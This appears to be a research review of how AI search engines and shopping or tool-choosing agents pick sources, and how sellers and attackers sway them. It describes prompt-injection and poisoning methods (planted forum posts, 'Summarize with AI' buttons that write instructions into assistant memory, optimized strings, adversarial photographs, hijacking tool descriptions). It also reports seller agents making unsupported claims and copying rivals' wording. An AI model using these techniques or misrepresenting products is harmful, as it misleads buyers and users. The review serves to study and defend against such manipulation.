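ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. This could be because the best pages are at the top, or because the model tends to cite whatever it reads first.

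To separate the two explanations, Chen and Koudas took eight real sources for each of 100 questions and showed them to the models in eight orders, so that every source appeared once in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, regardless of position.

Position therefore affects which sources ChatGPT cites, but it probably explains only a small part of why ChatGPT cites lower-ranked pages less often. Moving a source from last to first made ChatGPT 1.4 times as likely to cite it, whereas ChatGPT cited first-ranked pages over 12 times as often as those ranked 11 to 20. The engine's original ranking still predicted citations when the order was random, so it must reflect something about the pages that the model responds to. However, position could matter more in a list of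 26 pages than in a list of eight.

The result for Gemini looks very different from DEJAN's, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the first of two web pages 92% of the time. The two tests used different models and different tasks. A model that must pick one of two similar pages has to break the tie somehow, while a model writing an answer can cite both.

Relevance seems to decide most of the remaining cases. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, compared 949 pairs of retrieved pages in which the engine cited one page and not the other. They used a language model to diagnose what had gone wrong with the uncited page:

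- In 65.5% of pairs, it didn't contain the information that the question called for.
- In 23.6%, it had a technical problem, such as text that loads only when a browser runs a script.
- In 5.4%, it had the information but presented it badly.
- In 5.5%, the cause lay outside the page, for example when the engine preferred a higher-authority source with the same facts.

These figures probably overstate the role of relevance. The test checks whether the other page contains the evidence from the cited page, so a page with a different but equally good answer would fail. It also records only the first problem it finds, so authority counts only when nothing else is wrong.

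### Why FAQ blocks seem to help

Marketers often advise companies to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to their pages so that AI systems will cite those pages. Chen and Koudas found that, across websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Within the same website, pages with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

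This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here the website, is linked to both the supposed cause and the effect. FAQ blocks appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites but only 23% of those in the least-cited quarter.

Suppose a large provider and a small one each have 100 pages, and 80 of the large provider's pages and 20 of the small provider's have an FAQ block. Each of the large provider's pages gets 20 citations and each of the small provider's gets 5, with or without the block. Pages with a block still average (80 × 20 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 17 citations, while pages without one average (20 × 20 + 80 × 5) / 100 = 8.

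To remove the difference between websites, the study fits

y_pw = α_w + β · x_pw + ε_pw,

where y_pw is log₂(1 + citations) for page p on website w, x_pw lists the page's features, and ε_pw is the part left unexplained. Each website has its own baseline α_w, which absorbs whatever its pages have in common, such as a famous name. The coefficients β then reflect only differences between pages of the same website.

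The other recommended practices that the study tested also lost their apparent benefit. The table shows the difference in citations, in percent.

| Practice | Across websites | Within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1 | −3.4 |
| Summary box | +20.9 | +6.9 |
| Named author | +14.9 | −4.6 |
| Structured data (labels that software can read) | +7.5 | −5.3 |
| Faster page (by one standard deviation) | +11.7 | −1.1 |

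All the differences across websites are statistically significant, but none of those within a website are. This casts doubt on the advice in *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025), which calls metadata and structured data crucial. The paper itself acknowledges that a brand's reputation or incoming links might explain both why the pages are better and why they are cited more.

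The within-website comparison could still miss some benefits of FAQ blocks. If a block on one page helped the whole website, that benefit would be counted in the website's baseline. The main analysis also includes only pages with at least two citations, so it can't show whether a block helps an uncited page get its first citation.

Among pages of the same website, those that closely matched the questions people ask still got more citations. A one-standard-deviation closer match went with 14.1% more citations for a page when the match was in its title and 15.5% more when it was in its best-matching paragraph. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, while how often and how high a page appeared in the repeated searches explained 32%.

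This comparison favors retrieval because retrieval is the step just before citation. The 32% suggests where pages gain or lose citations, but it doesn't explain why the engine ranks them as it does. It also means that experiments that rewrite a page and test it against a fixed set of sources leave out retrieval, which is an important step.

### Brands named from memory

ChatGPT can name brands it learned about in training, even if they don't appear in the pages it retrieves and cites. In 46% of cases where it named a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the cited pages mentioned that brand. Users who see links below a recommendation may wrongly assume that the links support it.

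Chen and Koudas also tested whether a brand's name changes how the models rank products with identical facts. They wrote profiles of equal length from companies' own pages, replaced the brand names with placeholders, and added a third-party excerpt about each product. The model read about five products at a time and picked its top three, first without the names and then with them.

For ChatGPT's model, revealing the brand names changed the products' top-three rates 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did. For Gemini's, the ratio was 3.3. When the names were revealed to ChatGPT's model, Spectrum's rate fell by 33 percentage points and Google Fiber's rose by 12. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because Spectrum is known mainly for cable, which may be relevant to a question about fibre and was missing from the profile.

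Another version of the experiment rules out that defence. The experimenters told the models that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information, and rotated the names among the profiles. The same profile still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A model that ignored names and had no preference among the five products would put each one in its top three 60% of the time. The gap was smaller for Gemini's model, at 18 percentage points. Telling a model to disregard a cue didn't remove the cue's effect, just as it hadn't for position in the mock shop.

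### What makes a page convincing

Early research suggested that a page's influence on a model's answer depends mainly on how relevant the page seems to the question. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a contentious yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and one real paragraph supporting each answer. They measured each paragraph's win rate, which is how often the model's answer agreed with it, averaged over opposing paragraphs and both orders of presentation.

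Paragraphs had a substantially higher win rate when they began with a line saying they were about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral made no difference or lowered the win rate. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and overlook features that people consider important.

Ignoring the references was fairly reasonable, since a language model made the edits and the models being tested couldn't look references up. Responding to the added line is harder to defend, because the line contains no evidence. The tested models, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, were old and couldn't see which website a paragraph came from.

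Later studies added that information. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. They measured source preference as

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives table A's answer. If it is 50% without sources and 60% when a government agency is the source of A and a social media user is the source of B, SP is 0.10.

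The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account is a sensible default when no other information is available.

However, repetition could overturn this ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all the models preferred its answer to the government's. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two different users, they still preferred the government's. The models responded more to repeated text than to a second source, even though a second source adds evidence and a copy doesn't. The web is full of copied text, so a search engine could easily retrieve the same weak claim several times.

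### Familiar publishers and shops

Models also prefer some real publishers to others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably shifted the models' choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

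Some of these preferences look like reasonable use of reputation. The models chose papers labelled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. But GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name and only 53% when it was identified by its handle on the social network X, so the model didn't reliably recognize the two as the same organization.

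*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in live searches for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which wasn't shown where results came from, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The study then compared results that met the same requirements and rotated the lists to cancel out the effect of position. All 12 agents favoured some websites and avoided others. For example, all of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

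These preferences could outweigh how well a result met the requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of them. The agents selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better one came from an avoided website, 2% of the time when the reverse was true, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral.

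The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name alone. The study classifies a website as preferred because agents select its results, so any advantage that the separate model missed, such as a clearer description, would also count as source preference. Showing rather than hiding the web addresses and source names moved the preference scores by only about 6 percentage points in each direction, while the typical scores for the most common websites were +15 and −18.

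Swapping the source labels between two results isolates the effect of the source's name, which was still considerable in shopping. GPT-5.6-Luna selected a product 27 percentage points more often when it carried a preferred website's label, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 38.5 points more often.

One reason is that agents use the website to fill gaps in the listing. If a user sets a price limit and the listing has no price, an agent may assume a certain shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested.

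Training can also create such a preference where none existed. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the trained models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. The models had learned a real pattern in their training data, but they kept applying it when it no longer helped.

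Publisher names mattered much less in Chen and Koudas's product rankings, where revealing them changed the results only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as repeating the prompt did. The publisher's name was attached to a short excerpt, which appeared beside a full product profile. In the studies of source preference, the competing items were often equally good. Badges and persuasive sentences also influence shopping agents most when the options are equally good.

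### Third-party coverage

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative Engine Optimization* that AI search strongly favours "earned" media, meaning reviews and articles by independent publications, over companies' own pages and social media, while Google's results were more balanced. Later evidence doesn't support this preference as a general rule. In the home internet data, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. Among pages that ChatGPT ranked equally, the odds of a citation were 1.71 times as high for a brand's own page and 0.30 times as high for a Reddit thread.

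The results also depend on what counts as a third party. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) tracked citations in answers about particular brands and found that only 2.9% went to the brand's own website. Commercial pages of other companies, including competitors, received 75.2%, and technology and business media received 3.8%.

*The End of Rented Discovery* (2026), a study of hotel searches, argues that the apparent preference for earned media may partly reflect the questions researchers ask. For example, a provider's website is the natural source for the price of its plan, but an independent test is better evidence of which provider is most reliable.

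Third-party coverage seems to matter most for brands that the model didn't learn about in training. The odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were higher when a cited third-party page named it, by a factor of about 40 in the niche market and about four in home internet.

AI search engines often rely on official and reference sources for public topics. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, and government websites accounted for a third of those. Wikipedia was the most-cited website, as it was in an earlier audit of 11,000 real queries described in *User First Intelligence* (2026).

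### Pages written by AI

Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. Of the pages it could read, it classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%. The true figures may be higher, because in a test on websites known for publishing AI-written articles, the program missed almost a third of them.

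These figures don't show that the engines prefer AI-written pages. If 16% of the relevant pages on the web were AI-written, an engine with no preference would cite them at that rate.

Direct comparisons do show a preference for AI-written text, at least in older models. In the experiments that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalysed, five models chose between a human's and GPT-4's description of the same product. They picked GPT-4's version 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked it 36% of the time. AI-written text may also have an advantage in retrieval. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites several studies in which retrieval systems that use neural networks to compare texts ranked it above human text with the same meaning. Systems that match words gave mixed results.

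The models didn't clearly favour their own writing over that of other models. Across descriptions of products, academic papers and films, the estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A seller may therefore not need a different text for each AI system, since a description written by one model is likely to work with the others too.

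## How sellers and attackers get an option chosen

A seller who knows what sways agents can use that knowledge honestly, by describing a good product more clearly, or dishonestly, by inventing a recommendation or doctoring a photograph. The same technique can serve both purposes. For example, a seller can test ten descriptions on a language model and keep the one that sells best, whether or not it is true.

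### Rewriting a page to win more of the answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave generative engine optimization its name and a way to measure success. Their basic measure of a page's visibility is

visibility = words in the sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer.

If a sentence cites two pages, each page is credited with half of the sentence's words. A second version gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read. It multiplies each sentence's word count by exp(−k/n), where k is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences in the answer.

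Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words and cites a shop's page in one of them. The page's basic visibility is 20%. Its weighted visibility is 16.4% if the citation is in the first sentence and 7.4% if it is in the last.

To test rewriting, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again. Some of the nine rewriting methods changed only the style, for instance making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative. Others added statistics, quotations, references or keywords from the question.

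Adding statistics, quotations and references worked best, raising visibility by up to about 40%. On Perplexity, a commercial service, the best gain was 37%. These gains are relative, so a 40% gain would raise a page's share of the answer's words from 20% to 28%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the highest result on one measure in one set-up.

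The rewritten page was also always among the five pages the model read, so the main experiment did not test retrieval. The survey warns that rewriting a page can make it less likely to be retrieved. Adding statistics is honest only if they are true, and a language model that has to add numbers to a page without any may make them up.

### Why a later test found almost no benefit

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods on more than 1,900 requests and 16,000 documents. Three of the six subject areas were product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books), and three were questions about news, debates and general web topics. Most of the methods had almost no effect. Moving a document up the list that the model reads worked much better than rewriting it.

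The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Puerto and colleagues measure how early the answer cites a document, not how many words the answer gives it. If an answer still cites a page third after the page is rewritten, but gives it three sentences instead of one, the page's visibility rises sharply while its citation rank stays the same.

The better measure depends on what the page's owner wants. A health charity may care most about how much of its advice reaches the reader, while a headphone seller wants to be recommended first. Word count is a poor measure for the seller because an assistant that recommends five products usually writes a sentence or two about each.

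The headline numbers also measure different things. The 40% describes the best methods, whereas Puerto and colleagues tested whether each method reliably improves a document's rank in each subject area, and adjusted for the number of methods tested.

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested ten rewriting styles on lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. Six styles moved an item up by the equivalent of 0.7 to 1.1 places in a list of ten, and the other four had little effect.

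Rewriting may have worked better here than in C-SEO Bench because the requests were different. Nimase and colleagues used requests that named only a type of item, such as a blender, so the model had little to go on except how appealing each description was. When they replaced C-SEO Bench's original questions with such requests for a sample of its documents, the strongest rewriting style gained about 1.6 places. The sample had only 60 documents, but the result is consistent with shopping experiments, where wording matters most when the request doesn't settle the choice.

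### Repairing what is missing

More useful optimization starts by finding out why an engine didn't cite a page. Tian and colleagues built a system that compares an uncited page with a cited competitor, identifies the most likely problem, makes a specific repair and checks whether the engine now cites the page. If it doesn't, the system tries another. The system combines repairs from several questions to avoid tailoring a page to one phrasing, and the researchers tested the result on questions the system hadn't seen.

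The system's edits raised citation rates by a relative 15% to 40% while changing about 5% of the page. Generic rewriting methods changed 25% of the page but did worse, and they reduced citations on some specialist topics. Some pages stayed uncited whatever the system tried, because they faced dominant competitors.

Many of these repairs improve a page's merit as well as its visibility. Users benefit when a page adds relevant facts that it lacked, or when its text no longer depends on a script that the engine can't run. They benefit much less when a page states the same facts more forcefully.

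### One rewrite by a seller's agent

Allouah and colleagues measured purchases instead of citations in their seller experiment. In each of eight product categories, a buying agent first chose 200 times from the same eight products, shown in shuffled positions. The experimenters then picked one product at random from those the agent had bought at least once.

The seller's AI agent then rewrote that product's description, using the product's features, every competitor's market share and a screenshot of the shop. It was instructed not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buying agent then made its 200 choices again with the same shuffled layouts.

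On average, the rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the average hides a very uneven pattern. Only six of the 24 combinations of category and buyer had a statistically significant gain:

| Buying agent | Product | Gain in market share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover | 23.6 |
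| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Office lamp | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | iPhone cover | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Toothpaste | 9.0 |

If the averages weight all eight categories equally, the other 18 combinations gained an average of only about half a point. So a seller who tries this once will probably see little change, but has a fair chance of a gain that would normally take a large price cut or an advertising campaign. Since trying costs almost nothing, sellers have good reason to keep rewriting until something works.

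The experiment can't separate the effects of information and persuasion. The product stayed the same, but the seller's agent had a list of features, so some successful rewrites may have mentioned a real advantage that the old description left out. Others may have given the same information in words that made the buyer more likely to choose the product.

### Text optimized against a model

An attacker can also search for text that moves a product up the list, even if the text is meaningless. Kumar and Lakkaraju demonstrated this in 2024. According to Puerto and colleagues, the pair used descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and optimized a string of text that made the model begin its answer with a chosen machine. They promoted two of the ten machines this way.

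The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A program uses them to calculate which small changes to the string would make the desired answer more likely, tries some of those changes, keeps the best and repeats this hundreds of times. The result may look like gibberish to a person.

Nimase and colleagues compared this attack with 14 other methods, including the rewriting styles above. They used 729 items as targets, one at a time, and had a language model rank each list in ten random orders before and after the edit. Their measure is

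rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1).

The gain is 1 if an item moves from last place to first and 0 if it stays where it was. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.18 is about 1.6 places.

The table shows results for nine methods. The last column gives the share of edits that another language model flagged as attempts to influence a ranking, at a threshold where it also flagged 6% of the original descriptions. The second and last columns come from tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

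| Method | Moved to first place | Rank gain, Llama 3.1 8B | Rank gain, GPT-4o-mini | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search with feedback, text by Llama | 24% | 0.179 | 0.096 | 60% |
| Repeated search with feedback, text by Qwen | 22% | 0.177 | 0.099 | 22% |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 22% | 0.125 | 0.082 | 31% |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 15% | 0.105 | 0.071 | 76% |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 9% | 0.083 | 0.048 | 10% |
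| One persuasive addition, no feedback | 7% | 0.053 | 0.053 | 15% |
| StealthRank (uses the weights) | 10% | 0.031 | 0.034 | 100% |
| RAF (uses the weights) | 6% | 0.026 | 0.013 | 55% |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's attack (uses the weights) | 0% | 0.013 | −0.002 | 100% |

The attacks that used the model's weights did worst, although they required the most access to the model. The programs behind these attacks optimized the text for one set of instructions to the model, but Nimase and colleagues tested it with another. An attacker who didn't know a shop's exact instructions would face the same mismatch. One who did know them might do much better, but the study didn't test this.

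Feedback mattered more than access. In the most successful attack, a language model wrote a passage, checked where the ranking system placed the product, and improved the passage over several rounds. This took 74 rankings per product on average. When the same model wrote one passage without feedback, the product gained less than a third as much.

The poor result for Kumar and Lakkaraju's attack is weak evidence against it, because their released program produced usable text for only 30 of the 729 targets. All 30 came from one collection of products, on which no method gained more than 0.063.

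Nimase and colleagues also found that the choice of test can greatly change a result. The same StealthRank texts gained an average of 0.25 when scored with StealthRank's own program, but only 0.05 in the shared test. The two tests formatted the list, worded the request and handled order differently, and the study didn't isolate which difference mattered most. Success rates from separate attack papers are therefore very hard to compare.

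Text from the feedback search is also harder to spot than an optimized string. It reads like ordinary advertising and is more predictable to a language model than the original description, so a filter that looks for gibberish won't catch it. The AI judge caught many edits, but most of the combined rewrites and authoritative-tone edits it caught hadn't worked.

The gains are modest compared with those in some demonstrations of single attacks. No method gained a full place in a list of ten on GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the four models. All four are small or old, so the study provides little evidence of how well these attacks would work on the leading models of late 2026.

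The feedback search closely resembles the seller experiment, in which an agent used sales data to improve a description. Both use evidence of the model's preferences to write text that makes it more likely to choose an option. The main difference is that the seller's agent had instructions not to invent features.

### Photographs that look different to a model

The screenshots an agent shops from include product photographs, which the seller also controls. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a person still sees the original product but the model identifies a different one.

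A vision model converts each image into a list of numbers that represents its content. The attacker chooses a photograph and a target, such as a picture of a more expensive watch, and makes many tiny changes to the photograph's pixels until its numbers are close to the target's. In most tests, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Images optimized using publicly available vision models also fooled commercial models whose inner workings the attacker couldn't see.

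In one test, six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared photographs of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all six recommended the Casio. They all switched to the $50 watch after attackers altered its photograph so that the models' internal numerical representation of it resembled that of a $10,000 Rolex.

Attackers can use the same method to sabotage a competitor. With the original photographs, all six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung one. Most switched to the Samsung when the attackers altered the Apple Watch's photograph to resemble a toy watch made of candy, using changes half as large as usual.

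The test closest to real shopping used ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. Zhang and colleagues gave it a screenshot of Amazon search results for smart watches, with one product's photo replaced by an altered picture of a candy watch. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others.

These shopping tests are a few examples with hand-picked images, so they don't show how often the attack would work. The success rates of 22% to 100% in the study's abstract come from other tests, on misidentifying people and evading content filters.

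A real listing also contains text that can contradict the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacks worked less well on images with prominent text, because models read it accurately. A different brand name and a $50 price might make an agent doubt that it is looking at a Rolex. The model's explanation can also reveal the attack. When Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes over new ones, it called them Nike Air Jordans, an error that a user looking at the picture would probably notice.

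An agent that receives only text from a shop's data feed is immune to this attack. If an agent does use pictures, telling it to ignore badges or advertising wouldn't help. The model is comparing the products sensibly, not giving a superficial cue too much weight, but one of the products it compares isn't the one for sale.

### Planted posts in forums

A company can also influence an agent by posting a recommendation on a third-party forum that the agent is likely to read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on agents that run many web searches and write long reports with citations.

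The same forum pages keep turning up for different questions on a topic, so an attacker doesn't need to predict every search the agent will make. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. The attacker searches a topic repeatedly, notes which public pages recur, and adds a short recommendation to one of them.

The study used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. To avoid putting false information on the web, the experimenters altered the search results before the agent received them. They added about 13 words promoting a fictitious product or service to the extract from one page, and only when a real search had returned that page. The table gives the results in percent for three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini.

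| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fictitious product | Report named it, when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The second column is the product of the other two (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). The study's abstract emphasizes the last column, but a company that plants a post would care more about the second, because it can't make a search engine return the page.

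Agents seem more likely to name an invented option when it is plausible. When the altered page appeared, they named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. An unknown coin in a list of sound investments should raise more suspicion than an unknown local towing service.

This test favours the attacker in one respect, because the planted sentence always appears in the short extract that the agent reads. A real search engine chooses the extract and might leave the sentence out. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, typically around 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The experimenters altered up to three pages per topic. The planted text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the fictitious product appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

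A report can name a product without recommending it. One said only that some customers had turned to an invented service for help cancelling their contracts. Other reports were much worse, such as one that called an invented dating app the top choice for divorced men over 50.

The results may not carry over to commercial services, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't test without posting false content publicly. For the same questions, they found that sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so an attack through these sites probably has far fewer opportunities to affect OpenAI's service. The questions covered topics on which people often ask forums for advice, so the rates would be lower for a typical question.

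### Tool descriptions written to be chosen

Faghih and colleagues showed in experiments that ordinary edits to a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold. An attacker can use this sensitivity to wording to promote a harmful tool.

*ToolHijacker*, an attack published in 2025, splits a tool's description into two parts. One part matches the wording of likely requests so that the retrieval program shortlists the tool, and the other is meant to get the model to choose it. The attacker doesn't need access to the target agent and can practise on substitute models.

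*ToolTweak*, also from 2025, repeatedly adjusts a tool's name and description and keeps the changes that work. This raised how often agents chose the tool from about 20% of the time to as much as 81%. In the *Attractive Metadata Attack*, from the same year, the attacker's tools have valid, natural-looking metadata. The attack succeeded 81% to 95% of the time in ten simulated scenarios. Agents also leaked private data to the tools while still completing the user's task, so the user would have little reason to suspect an attack.

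These success rates come from different tests, so they don't show which attack is strongest. Still, they make it doubtful that an agent can recognize a dangerous tool from its description alone.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying some of these methods on real users. The best-documented case is in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers on attempts to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to use in later ones, so an instruction that gets into this memory can affect recommendations long after the user has forgotten where it came from.

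Some companies have put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and sometimes links in emails. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons was available online, advertised as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

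Microsoft documents attempts, but not how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. Its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract after clicking such a button is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious. But its count covers only links its researchers happened to see, mainly in email traffic, so the practice could be much more widespread.

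The other case involves r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there to influence chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. In late May 2026, the moderators announced that they would ban new standalone posts on both subjects, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

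This case rests on the moderators' account. Their announcement also gave a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use in the forum as reasons for the ban. Neither report measures whether the companies' posts changed any chatbot's answer.

In response to the news, Zhang and colleagues simulated what such posts could do. They collected 460 questions from forums about supplements and similar substances, and added a short recommendation for a nonexistent compound to a search extract from Reddit. The agent received the altered extract for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of its reports. It used GPT-4o-mini, so a newer agent might be more careful. But many of the real substances in these questions also lack reliable evidence, so even a careful agent may find few better sources than the forum.

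## What happens when every seller optimizes

A seller can gain a lot by rewriting a listing while its rivals do nothing, but much of that gain comes from the rivals' sales, and the rivals can rewrite their listings too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that a method that works for one seller may gain nothing once everyone uses it. It recommends testing each method with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the documents rewritten. Buyers' main concern is whether they can still find the better option after all the sellers have adapted.

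### A market of real tools

Tang and colleagues tested this with the ten Amazon data tools and ten Instagram data tools, all from the Apify store, a marketplace for such tools. They had already measured the merit of the Amazon tools, and they measured the Instagram tools in the same way. Each of the 360 questions per platform asks for one of twelve facts about a product or account, such as a product's price. The best Amazon tool can answer 92% of the Amazon questions, and four of the ten can't answer any.

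Each tool has a seller agent, and all ten sellers in a market run on the same model. The seller receives the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of its output. It also gets every tool's current description and how often buyers chose each tool in the last round. Its only objective is to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions mention neither exaggeration nor honesty. It can rewrite the tool's description in at most 300 characters but can't mention price.

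The buyers are two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer sees the ten descriptions in a new random order and calls one tool. The first round uses the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers can rewrite them before each of the next 19 rounds. Five seller models, two buyers and two platforms make 20 markets.

In all 20, the sellers came to claim more facts than the vendors had. The vendors' Amazon descriptions claimed an average of 0.4 facts each that the tool failed to return for most products. By the last five rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the seller models and to 5.6 for the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tang and colleagues call this growth in claims "toolflation".

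The table shows how often, in percent, buyers chose a tool that could answer the question and how often they chose the most capable tool. The success figures are ranges across the two buyers, and the share figures are averages.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Success, Amazon | Success, Instagram | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 87–89 | 74–80 | 63 | 80 |
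| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92 | 78–92 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93 | 89–92 | 49 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94 | 90–93 | 47 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90 | 75 | 21 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31 | 40 | 11 | 16 |

With four of the five seller models, buyers suffered little harm when every seller optimized, and they often benefited. Their success rate rose overall in 11 of those 16 markets, probably because the sellers listed specific facts, which made it easier to match a tool to a question. The best tool often lost customers, but almost all of them went to other capable tools. With DeepSeek sellers, for example, the best Amazon tool lost two-thirds of its share, but buyers succeeded about as often as before.

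### When the descriptions stop differing

The Gemini sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools and listed facts that were missing from their own output records. By the end, about half of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the records they had seen. The overlap in wording between two descriptions rose from about 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the Amazon tools is a database of sellers' contact details, which can't answer any of the questions. In one market, no buyer chose it until its seller started to present it as a source of product data. It then won up to 53 of the 360 choices in a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied the product tools again.

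Once the descriptions were nearly the same, buyers picked the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Because the order was random, this amounted to choosing a tool at random. Buyers' success on the Amazon questions fell from about 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

As in the shopping experiments, position mattered most when the options were otherwise similar. While the descriptions still differed, order had little effect on what the same two buyers chose under the same instructions.

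These buyers were more exposed than most real ones because they saw no vendor names, reviews or usage figures, couldn't switch to another tool, and started every question with no memory of which tools had failed. Copying may also have spread faster because the sellers all used the same model. Tang and colleagues didn't test markets where sellers used different models.

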